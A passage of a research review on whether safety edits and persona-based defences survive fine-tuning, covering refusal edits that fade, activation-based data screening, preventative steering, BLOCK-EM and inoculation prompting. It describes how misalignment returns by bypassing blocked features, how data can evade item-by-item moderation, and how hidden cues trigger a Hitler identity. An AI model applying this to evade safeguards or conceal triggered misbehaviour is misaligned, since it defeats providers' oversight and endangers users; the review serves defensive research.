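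| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.98 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the refusal edit's effect and reinforcement learning undid 2%. Glass and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the two methods, because the datasets and settings differed. Reinforcement learning used a tenth of the learning rate and fewer than half as many steps. It also learns from the model's own answers, so a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward.

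The brevity edit lasted better on average, scoring 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.03 after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the difference after supervised fine-tuning to the data, which contained refusals but few examples that opposed brevity. But after supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models scored between 1.00 and 1.22, while Qwen scored 0.29 and SOLAR −0.03. All five models were fine-tuned on the same data, so its content alone cannot explain the variation between them.

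Qwen and SOLAR also lost most of the refusal edit. The cause is more likely something about the models than the partial refusal edit that only those two received, because all five models received the same kind of brevity edit and the same two lost it. A developer can therefore infer little about one model from a good result on another.

SOLAR's score of −0.04 probably exaggerates how much of the edit's effect it lost. When the researchers fine-tuned the unedited SOLAR on the same data, its refusal rate rose from 60% to 79%. The edited version reached only 62%, so the edit still reduced refusals somewhat. In the other four models, the same fine-tuning changed the unedited version's refusal rate by no more than three percentage points.

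### An intact edit with a lost effect

The obvious explanation for the returning refusals is that training simply reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this by comparing two changes to the weights: E, the change they made when they edited the model, and U, the change that the later training made. They calculated the fraction of the edit that training undid as

rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two changes weight by weight and adds up the results, and ‖E‖² is the same calculation for E with itself. In a toy model with two weights, let the edit be E = (−3, 4). If training changes the weights by (3, −4), it undoes the edit completely and rev is 1. If training changes them by (4, 3), it makes an equally large change, but at a right angle to the edit, and rev is 0.

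Across the 20 training runs, rev averaged 0.09%. The highest value, 0.79%, came from SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning, the run in which the refusals returned completely.

A separate measure, the vector recovery ratio, tracks how strongly the edited matrices write along the removed direction. It is 0 immediately after the edit and 1 if the original strength returns. It averaged 0.004 and stayed below 0.02 in every run. Runs with more recovery in the weights did not have significantly more recovery in behaviour (correlation 0.23, p = 0.32), although 20 runs are too few to reliably detect a modest relationship.

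Training changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one. But in the Llama models with the refusal edit, where the researchers could make the comparison directly, these changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the pattern the edit had removed.

Glass and colleagues infer that the edit still blocks the model's original route to refusal, but that training strengthens other routes or builds new ones. They cite earlier work showing that training designed to make refusal independent of the usual direction can succeed, and suggest that routine training may have the same effect by accident.

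Other routes seem to exist. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) examines refusal in two 4-billion-parameter models. In the Gemma model, blocking the main refusal direction at one layer lowered the refusal rate from 95.3% to 48.4%. Blocking three other directions instead lowered it to 26.6%. The corresponding rates in the Qwen model were 96.1%, 69.5% and 59.4%. A model with several refusal directions could lose one and rely more on the rest, but nobody has shown that this happened in Glass and colleagues' models.

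Glass and colleagues did not trace the routes or establish whether the models built new ones. They also did not test whether the recovered refusals still depend on the original direction, for example by steering against it again. The models may simply have regained some ability to write along that direction, because a change that is small across a whole matrix can have a large effect on particular inputs. Suppose a matrix originally wrote along d using 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, giving the weights a total length of 100. If training restores a weight of 2 on just one input, the length is only 2% of the original. But if that input is very active whenever a request is harmful, the refusal direction would return on those requests. Measuring the fine-tuned models' activations on harmful requests would help to distinguish this from a new route.

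Under either explanation, a developer can't confirm that a safeguard works by checking that the edit is still in the weights. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. A provider that hosts fine-tuned models can do this, but the developer of an open model rarely sees what others have done with their copies.

### From refusal to identity

Glass and colleagues tested refusal and style, not identity. An equivalent edit for identity might strengthen the assistant direction or remove the direction of an unwanted character, such as the toxic persona that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. A single direction probably misses part of the assistant persona, so either edit could leave other ways to change the model's identity from the moment of release.

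The training in these experiments was also far milder than an attack. The 69% loss occurred with only about 260 refusals in a dataset of 262,144 examples, whereas an attacker could make every example demonstrate the unwanted character. We don't know how quickly the loss grows with the number of opposing examples, because the researchers didn't vary that number. Still, since the edit faded during training that wasn't designed to remove it, there is little reason to expect it to survive a deliberate attack.

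A more serious difference is that the refusal edit removed a safeguard, which fine-tuning then restored, whereas the developer of a safe model would want the edit to keep out something harmful. Glass and colleagues suggest that refusal may have returned easily because the model had already learned to refuse. If unwanted characters were unfamiliar to the model, an attacker would have to teach them from scratch, and the edit might last longer.

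But models seem to have learned these characters already. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and that directions taken from those early versions of a model still steer the finished chat model. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they steered two models along the Assistant Axis before any post-training. The models continued "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant. They conclude that the axis mostly draws on helpful human characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

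Work by Gröger and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can reach such characters with little training. They split the effect of LoRA fine-tuning into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. For traits such as answering in a particular language, persona or format, the constant part alone kept 88% of what the training had achieved. They interpret this as the training selecting an ability the model already has. The evidence is indirect because their models had no edits to work around, but it suggests that an attacker who wants a different character usually doesn't have to teach the model much.

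The best evidence in favour of edited weights comes from an edit that strengthened refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on a harmless instruction dataset, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.8% to 82.7%. When they strengthened refusal in the weights before the same fine-tuning, the rate afterwards was 98.6%. Making the edit after fine-tuning raised the rate only to 85.5%. This is encouraging for developers whose customers might weaken refusal by accident, but the result comes from one small model and a dataset that did not train it to give harmful answers.

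The researchers also tested their edit against "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which are closer to identity because they tell a model to play a character without restrictions. In Qwen2.5-7B, without further fine-tuning, the edit reduced the success rate of these prompts from 40.3% to 11.7%. This is only a little evidence about identity, because the test, like the one for the cap, measured harmful answers.

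A company that hosts the model has better options than an edit made before fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering where it is available, because the provider can recompute the direction after each round of training. The provider can also write the direction into the fine-tuned weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes such a repair on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data. The paper reports that fine-tuning can change the layer where the refusal direction is easiest to find, but that writing the original model's direction into the new layer still reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%.

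People who run their own copies have no such provider to repair the model, and some will want to remove the safeguard. Glass and colleagues note that targeted fine-tuning by someone with unrestricted access "can trivially remove all safety filters", and they do not claim that embedded steering is an exception. If the developer has only strengthened a direction, a user can weaken it with the same algebra. Removing a direction destroys information that algebra alone cannot recover, but the fine-tuned Llama models began refusing again without recovering most of it.

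## Screening fine-tuning data by the activations it produces

A provider that trains models on customers' data can reject the examples most likely to change the model's character before training begins. Text filters search the examples for harmful content. Activation-based screening measures how the model represents each example, so it might also catch damaging examples that look harmless. Few independent studies have tested this screening, and they measure traits such as malice, sycophancy and refusal rather than the assistant identity.

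### The projection-difference score

Each fine-tuning example consists of a prompt x and an answer y that the customer wants the model to learn. The provider first has the unmodified model write its own answer, y′, to the same prompt. It then runs both answers through that model, averages the activations over each answer, and compares the averages along a persona vector v. In the form given by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, the score is

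score = ⟨v, a(x, y)⟩ − ⟨v, a(x, y′)⟩,

where a(x, y) is the average activation for answer y to prompt x. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model would show on its own. Lambert describes the score as a way to flag individual examples that conventional content filters miss.

In the invented example below, v is a direction for malice and the provider flags any score above 1.

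| Prompt | Training answer | Projection, training answer | Projection, model's own answer | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? | Boil it with diluted vinegar | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | No |
| Can I stop my antibiotics early? | Yes, doctors just want to sell you pills | 3.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Write a villain's speech for my play | A menacing speech | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | No |

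The villain's speech has the highest projection of the three, but the model would have written something almost as menacing itself, so training on it should change little. A filter that used only the projection of the training answer would flag the speech before the medical advice.

Kowal and colleagues show that the score is a rough approximation of a more expensive method. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a trait, the estimate is

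influence = gᵀH⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on the example, g is the gradient of the trait's projection, and H describes how the error curves around the trained weights, averaged over the training data. If we replace H with the identity matrix and ignore how weights produce activations, only the overlap between v and the example's effect on the activations remains. The gap between the two answers stands in for that effect. Dropping H removes the term that describes the rest of the dataset, so the score treats each example almost as if the model were training on it alone.

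These shortcuts reduced the time needed to score 1,000 examples from 1,170 seconds with the full method to 142 seconds. Leaving out the model's own answers reduced it to 57 seconds.

### Removing the worst examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the score on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned a small Qwen or Llama model on the rest, and had another model rate its answers for malice or sycophancy.

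The score worked well when the training data resembled the questions used to test the model. For malice, it beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice. It was less reliable than influence functions on the mathematical mistakes, where the version that needs less computation sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. This weakness matters for emergent misalignment, because the resulting misbehaviour can have little to do with the subject of the training data. The test is only partly independent, because the models and datasets came from the original persona-vector project.

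A small share of the examples caused most of the harm. Training on only the most harmful 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole mixture. If this holds generally, a provider could prevent much of the harm by rejecting a small part of a customer's data.

The researchers also tested a real dataset, OpenAssistant, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. Training on all of it raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples ranked safest by the version that needs less computation gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8, though there was little malice to prevent.

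*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports error rates for a related use of persona vectors, monitoring the model during fine-tuning instead of screening the data. Detectors based on a single malice vector had a false-positive rate of 8.4% and missed 14.7% or 16.6% of harmful cases, depending on the classifier. If data screening had similar error rates and 1 in 100 customer fine-tuning jobs were harmful, the provider would get about ten false alarms for every harmful job it caught.

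### Screening for lost refusals

Two other methods look for ordinary data that weakens refusal. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) score an example by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful answers or to those of refusals. They ranked examples from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of 1,000. Before fine-tuning, 3.5% of harmful requests from one benchmark succeeded. This rose to 39% after training on the worst-ranked examples and 18.5% after training on random ones, and fell to 0% after training on the best-ranked.

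The ranking clearly contains information about safety, but removing the flagged examples from ordinary datasets helped much less. On a different benchmark, the success rate for Qwen2.5 trained on code was 31.5%, compared with 37.5% for a random baseline. For Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics, it was 14.5% in both cases.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for these modest gains. They score examples along a direction for compliance, found by contrasting harmful answers with refusals to the same requests. In their experiments, models fine-tuned on harmless data could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but had become more likely to comply. The researchers attribute this change to the cumulative effect of all the training examples. If they are right, removing the worst examples will slow the loss of refusals but not stop it.

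### Comparison with text filters

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compared persona vectors with text filters on data that is false but not harmful. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the most absurd.

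They then taught the model single false facts, for example that Britain voted in 2016 to remain in the European Union. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any false-fact dataset they screened, and GPT-4o, judging harm, flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged between 76% and 99% of openly bad medical and financial advice, but Llama Guard also flagged 48.8% of prudent financial advice.

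The datasets of false facts projected higher than matched true ones on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. However, the projections were poor at predicting how much a dataset would misalign the model, which is what a provider needs to know. The researchers produced two versions of each false dataset, one by instructing the model to assert the falsehood and the other by describing a world in which it was true. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the two had similar projections on most traits. Only the sycophancy projection separated them for every fact examined, and the researchers suspect that this reflects the wording of their instructions.

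No single threshold worked for every subject either. Within each of the four subjects, projections onto the dishonesty vector rose as the answers became more wrong, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across all 20 datasets, however, their correlation with the resulting misalignment was only 0.05. The correlation for the machiavellianism vector was 0.78, but a provider would have had to know in advance to rely on that vector. These were projections of the training answers alone, so subtracting the projections of the model's own answers might remove some of the differences between subjects.

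A falsehood detector would also flag some honest customers' data, because examples that correct a model's outdated information contradict what the model learned earlier.

### Harmless facts that add up to a character

Data is hardest to screen when no single item is objectionable. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset from earlier work in which the answers to 90 questions match Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the assistant names Wagner as its favourite composer. Another 3,000 examples are ordinary instructions and mathematics problems.

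GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this mixture still identified as ChatGPT in normal use. When prompts shared a distinctive cue with the 90 questions, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses, and 11% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned. This tests identity directly, using a dataset designed to change it. A provider who tested the finished model without the cue would have found nothing wrong.

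Scoring the items one at a time for malice would probably fail, because liking Wagner isn't malicious. Projecting their activations onto the Assistant Axis might work better. An unmodified model asked for its favourite composer will often reply that, as an AI, it doesn't have one. A training answer that claims a human taste could therefore project much lower on the axis than the model's own answer. The provider would learn that the data weakens the assistant identity, though not which character replaces it. The check would also flag data from a company that wants its chatbot to play a friendly mascot. None of the studies above tested this method.

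### Scoring the dataset as a whole

Averaging scores over many items can reveal a shift too small to see in any one of them. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the 90 biographical answers score 0.3 higher on average than the other answers. The average of those 90 scores has a standard error of 1/√90, or about 0.11, so the shift would be detectable. But across all 3,090 examples, the shift raises the average by only 0.009, about half the standard error of 0.018, which is too small to detect.

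Grouping similar examples first would avoid this dilution. Kowal and colleagues grouped their opinions dataset by the sparse-autoencoder features each example activated, then removed whole groups. This reduced malice in the retrained model, and they suggest that screening groups may be sounder than screening single examples. However, their data was openly misaligned, whereas the 90 biographical answers are incriminating only in combination. If each answer has a malice score of exactly zero, the average is also zero, so adding or averaging separate scores can't detect the problem.

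A model can combine the facts itself if it reads them together. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 biographical facts about a character in a prompt and then asked questions about identity and values. They describe the facts as "individually innocuous", with a signal that emerges cumulatively, and treat the resulting change of identity as an attack to defend against. A provider could similarly put groups of training examples into one prompt, ask the model who it is, and measure the projection of its reply on the Assistant Axis. The provider would have to group the examples well, because a random set of 32 from the Hitler dataset would contain, on average, only one biographical answer.

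In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) judged whole fine-tuning jobs because attackers can craft data that passes moderation item by item. They gave an AI agent the dataset and access to the model before and after training, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent used text and behaviour, not activations. They tested it on eight attacks that use such data, including one that gives the model a new, obedient identity, and on five harmless jobs, running 20 audits of each.

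At a false-positive rate of 1%, the agent detected 23.1% of the attacks when it could only view the data and 56.2% when it had every tool, including questioning the trained model. The second figure is sensitive to small changes because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so 1% is a single false alarm. At the same rate, the agent with every tool except the ability to run code detected only 4.2%, but at a false-positive rate of 5% these two versions were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.5%. Still, the gain over viewing the data alone suggests that a provider should inspect the trained model as well as the data before letting a customer use it.

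### Who can refuse the data

A fine-tuning service can reject any customer's data, so screening can make an attack harder even if it misses some harmful data. Nobody has shown how well the projection-difference score detects data designed to keep the score low, though customers of a closed model would find such data harder to design because they can't read the model's activations. A provider could also train on borderline data while steering the model's activations to prevent a change of character.

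Screening does nothing once the weights are public, because people who fine-tune their own copies don't have to show anyone the data. The developer can still filter the data used for pretraining.

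## Constraining activations while a model is fine-tuned

Even careful screening of customers' data will miss some examples that would change the model's character. The provider can limit their effect during training by adding a vector to the model's activations, penalising certain changes in them, or altering the prompts and the mix of examples. The result is an ordinary set of weights that needs no extra code to run.

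All these methods require the defender to run the training, so they suit fine-tuning services but do nothing against people who train their own copies. Researchers have tested them almost entirely on data that causes misalignment, not on data that attackers have adapted to the defence.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning:

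h ← h + εv,

where v is the persona vector and ε sets the strength. The provider removes the vector before anyone uses the model. Pushing a model towards malice seems an odd way to keep it harmless, but the vector supplies the malice that the training data call for, so the weights don't have to learn it.

Suppose a model's activations have a projection of 1 onto a malice vector of length 1, and the answers in the customer's data are easiest to produce with a projection of 3. Training then changes the weights until the projection reaches 3.

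| Added during training | Projection when training starts | Change the weights learn | Projection in use, without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| 2v | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4v | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| −2v | −1 | +4 | 5 |

Real training is more complicated, but several experiments are consistent with this account. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and scored the resulting model's malice from 0 to 100. Preventative steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3 on moderately malicious data and from 91.7 to 33.3 on intensely malicious data. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice in place.

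The researchers also looked at the training signal, which is the change in each activation that would make the customer's answer more likely. On malicious data, this signal normally points along the malice vector. Adding the vector reversed it, as in the third row of the table. That row also implies that steering can reduce a trait the model already has. When the researchers continued training an already malicious model on the same kind of data, its score was 61 points lower with steering than without it. Removing the reversed part of the signal weakened the defence but didn't eliminate it, so the reversal explains only part of the effect.

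The last row shows why a provider shouldn't simply steer a model away from the trait during training. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf discusses, steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They ran each condition only once.

Preventative steering can also interfere with what the customer wants. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters to see whether the model would still learn a harmless habit from the same examples. The model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals without steering and 50.8% with it. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

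Constraining activations does less harm in other cases. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it more likely to hallucinate. Steering the finished model away from hallucination brought the hallucination rate back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 37%. Preventative steering achieved the same reduction while keeping accuracy at 79%.

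Steering against one trait can change others. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used a hallucination vector while fine-tuning three models on data full of hallucinations. The models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases, but harmful requests succeeded much less often, with the success rate in Qwen2.5-7B falling from 72.3% to 4.4%. The training data had probably weakened refusal, and the vector counteracted this. With a sycophancy vector, the effects were smaller and differed in direction between benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts fell on another. A provider that used a vector against an unwanted identity would therefore need to test refusal separately.

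### Removing directions during training

A provider can also delete a direction during training instead of adding to it. Nadaf's projection works this way. In Qwen2.5-14B, it prevented emergent misalignment, reducing the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on, with adherence falling from 90% to zero. A harmless fine-tune kept its full effect under the same projection. Nadaf cautions that neither result is independent evidence about learning, because both come from the same alignment scores.

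The projection had to act on the activations. When Nadaf applied it to the weight updates instead, the model became about as misaligned as before (26.6%, compared with 26.7%).

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in which a person or another model reads examples that strongly activate each candidate direction and decides which directions to remove.

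### How BLOCK-EM selects features

Some of these methods require someone to name the unwanted trait in advance. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, ICML 2026) instead searches for the features that cause misalignment, then penalises the model for moving them in the harmful direction.

The researchers began with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the original and one fine-tuned on bad financial advice. A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 20 of 32 into about 131,000 features. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour, then kept the 250 features whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning and the 250 whose average activity fell most.

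Many of these features could have changed without affecting behaviour, so the researchers steered with each one in both directions. If a feature causes misalignment, steering the original model towards it should induce misalignment, and steering the misaligned model away from it should repair the misalignment. About 80 features did best in these tests.

Strong steering can make a model incoherent, which would make comparisons between features unfair. So for each shortlisted feature, the researchers found the greatest steering strength at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They ranked the features by their effects at that strength and kept the top 20.

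The steering tests helped select better features to penalise. Penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment at all. Penalising the 20 whose activity changed most, without testing whether they affected behaviour, gave only part of the benefit.

### The one-sided penalty

During the customer's fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same examples as the model in training. The penalty compares their features:

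L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ₊ max(z − z₀, 0)² + Σ₋ max(z₀ − z, 0)² ]

Here z is a feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in the original. The first sum covers the selected features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers those that fall. The provider then minimises

L_total = L_training + λL_block,

where L_training is the ordinary fine-tuning error and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

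Suppose a feature that rises with misalignment has an activity of 0.5 in the original model. If training raises it to 0.9, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. If training lowers it to 0.2, there is no penalty. The model can still change in every other respect, which is meant to let it learn the customer's task.

### BLOCK-EM's results

After one pass through the bad financial advice, 40% of the unprotected model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from zero in the original. The rate was 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of the answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better trade-off by freezing layers 21 to 32, which the penalty can't influence. This cut misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence.

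The researchers also reused the 20 features from financial advice while training models on six other datasets, including bad health advice, bad legal advice and vulnerable code. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. This matters because a provider can't fine-tune a misaligned model on every customer's data to find out what to block.

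"Performance" here means giving the bad advice that the training data teach. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose this test because it is demanding: the penalty has to stop the harm from spreading while still letting the model learn the harmful task. The penalty therefore would not stop a customer from fine-tuning a model to give dangerous financial advice.

They also compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives:

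- preventative steering
- inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts
- steering the finished model each time it runs
- KL regularisation, which penalises the model for giving different probabilities to the next token than the original model does

BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more at the same task performance, averaged over the six datasets and a range of strengths for each method. The comparison didn't include mixing in harmless data, which did best in another study.

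### Misalignment returns with longer training

The results above come from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even with large penalty weights. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model became misaligned without strengthening the blocked features on its training data. A provider monitoring only those features during training would not have detected the problem.

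The researchers considered three explanations:

- **The features changed meaning.** Fine-tuning may have altered the activations so much that the original 20 features no longer tracked what they used to.
- **The set was incomplete.** Other directions in layer 20 may also be able to carry misalignment.
- **Later layers bypassed the block.** Layers 21 to 32 may have learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that looked harmless at layer 20.

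Their evidence against the first explanation is fairly weak. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations accurately after the longer training, which suggests that its features still describe the activations, but some features may have changed meaning even so.

The case against the third is stronger. When the researchers froze all the later layers and repeated the training, misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on those layers changing. In the model where misalignment had returned, they then replaced the layer-20 activation with the original model's for every generated token. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The retrained later layers therefore couldn't produce misaligned answers without the retrained model's activations at layer 20.

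The most likely remaining explanation was other directions in layer 20 or in the layers that feed it. To look for them, the researchers repeated their feature search on the model in which misalignment had returned. The 20 best new features could also induce and repair misalignment, though less effectively. Their average score, which adds the two effects, was 14%, compared with 24% for the original set.

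Training with 100 features drawn from both searches gave consistently lower misalignment over several passes. This supports the idea that the first set was incomplete, but the new set was also five times as large. In the researchers' shorter tests, the number of features mattered much more than which model they came from, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more features rather than the particular ones that had taken over. They also found that a strong penalty on a large set can make training unstable, so a provider can't simply keep adding features.

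This is the clearest experimental example of unwanted behaviour moving to a part of the activations that the safeguard does not cover, a problem that also threatens the activation cap. The data rewarded bad advice and the penalty discouraged one way of producing it, so with further training the model learned another. This happened without anyone trying to evade the penalty.

Stopping fine-tuning early may avoid the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually learn their task before they become misaligned. Early stopping prevented emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. The study didn't use BLOCK-EM, but its results suggest that many honest customers wouldn't need the long training that made BLOCK-EM fail.

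### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering, but uses a prompt instead of a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began every training example with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and left it out when they tested the model. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on three datasets.

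They attribute the effect to how surprising the data are. A harmful answer is less surprising when the prompt asks for malice, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its usual character in all contexts. In a simpler test, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the prompt, the trained model answered in English but often still used capitals.

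Grant and colleagues found that the two methods work differently, despite their similarity. Inoculation prompts made the malicious training answers more likely, as Tan and colleagues' explanation implies, while preventative steering could make them less likely. Inoculation also brought the training signal along the malice vector close to zero but did not reverse it, which may be why it barely reduced malice that a model already had.

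### Mixing in safe examples

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues took the position of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice.

Their most successful method adds examples from a general instruction dataset to the customer's data. To choose the examples, they compared an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones:

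score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + c)

L is the average surprise per token of an answer under each kind of model, and c is a small constant that keeps very low values of L_aligned from dominating the ranking. A high score means an aligned model would be much more likely than a misaligned one to give the answer, so training on it should pull the model back towards its usual character. The researchers excluded refusals because including them had made the models' answers to ordinary questions less coherent. To simulate an unfamiliar customer, they never used a misaligned model trained on the dataset they were defending against.

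The table gives averages over the four datasets, with one training run for each. Every method that mixes in data adds 5% as many examples as the customer's data contains.

| Method | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL regularisation | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
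| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Inoculation prompting did much worse here than in Tan and colleagues' experiments, although Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in a 32-billion-parameter model. A sixth method, which penalised every change to activations at selected layers, had almost no effect at the strength tested. BLOCK-EM's careful choice of features probably accounts for much of its success, because penalising changes to activations is not enough by itself.

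Preventative steering had the lowest rate of misalignment, but it kept a 3-billion-parameter model from improving through reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With a malice vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and steering towards malice probably made those attempts too poor to learn from. Inoculation prompting and mixing in safe examples did not cause this problem.

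KL regularisation had a different weakness. When the researchers redefined arithmetic symbols such as the plus sign, models trained with it couldn't learn the new meanings. A model could still learn to answer questions in Faroese, so it is unclear how much this weakness would affect real customers.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected examples because these leave the model free to learn its task. But when the task is harmful, the model learns that too, and the last column of the table shows that it still gives bad medical advice to people who ask about medicine.

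### Effects on identity

These experiments measure misalignment and character traits. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested identity more directly in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* by asking fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most of the misaligned models named their true developer or model family less often and gave many different descriptions of themselves. The researchers conclude that the training had destabilised the assistant's character without replacing it with a coherent villainous one.

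If they are right, blocking one villainous persona may not be enough to preserve the identity. Tagade and colleagues tried reinforcing it by mixing a model's answers to questions about itself into the training data. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on unpopular tastes in art, this reduced misalignment more than ordinary safe examples or inoculation prompting did. Combining it with inoculation prompting worked better still. The test covered one model and one dataset, and the largest mix increased the training data by half.

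### Misbehaviour hidden behind a context

A low rate of misalignment on standard questions can be misleading. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues reported that three common remedies leave models misaligned on prompts that resemble their training data, even though the models behave well on other prompts.

The first remedy is to dilute the bad data with harmless data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers to the same questions as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

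An everyday topic can also be the cue. In another dataset, fish recipes contained poison and all other recipes were safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The second remedy, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, worked much better. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was close to zero on standard questions. With the Python prompt it was 0.41%, which is still low but about ten times the rate without the prompt.

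With the third remedy, inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself becomes a cue for the unwanted behavior. In the most direct test of identity, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the dataset of harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, using the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Inoculation had made the unwanted identity harder to find in these models, but more consistent once it was triggered.

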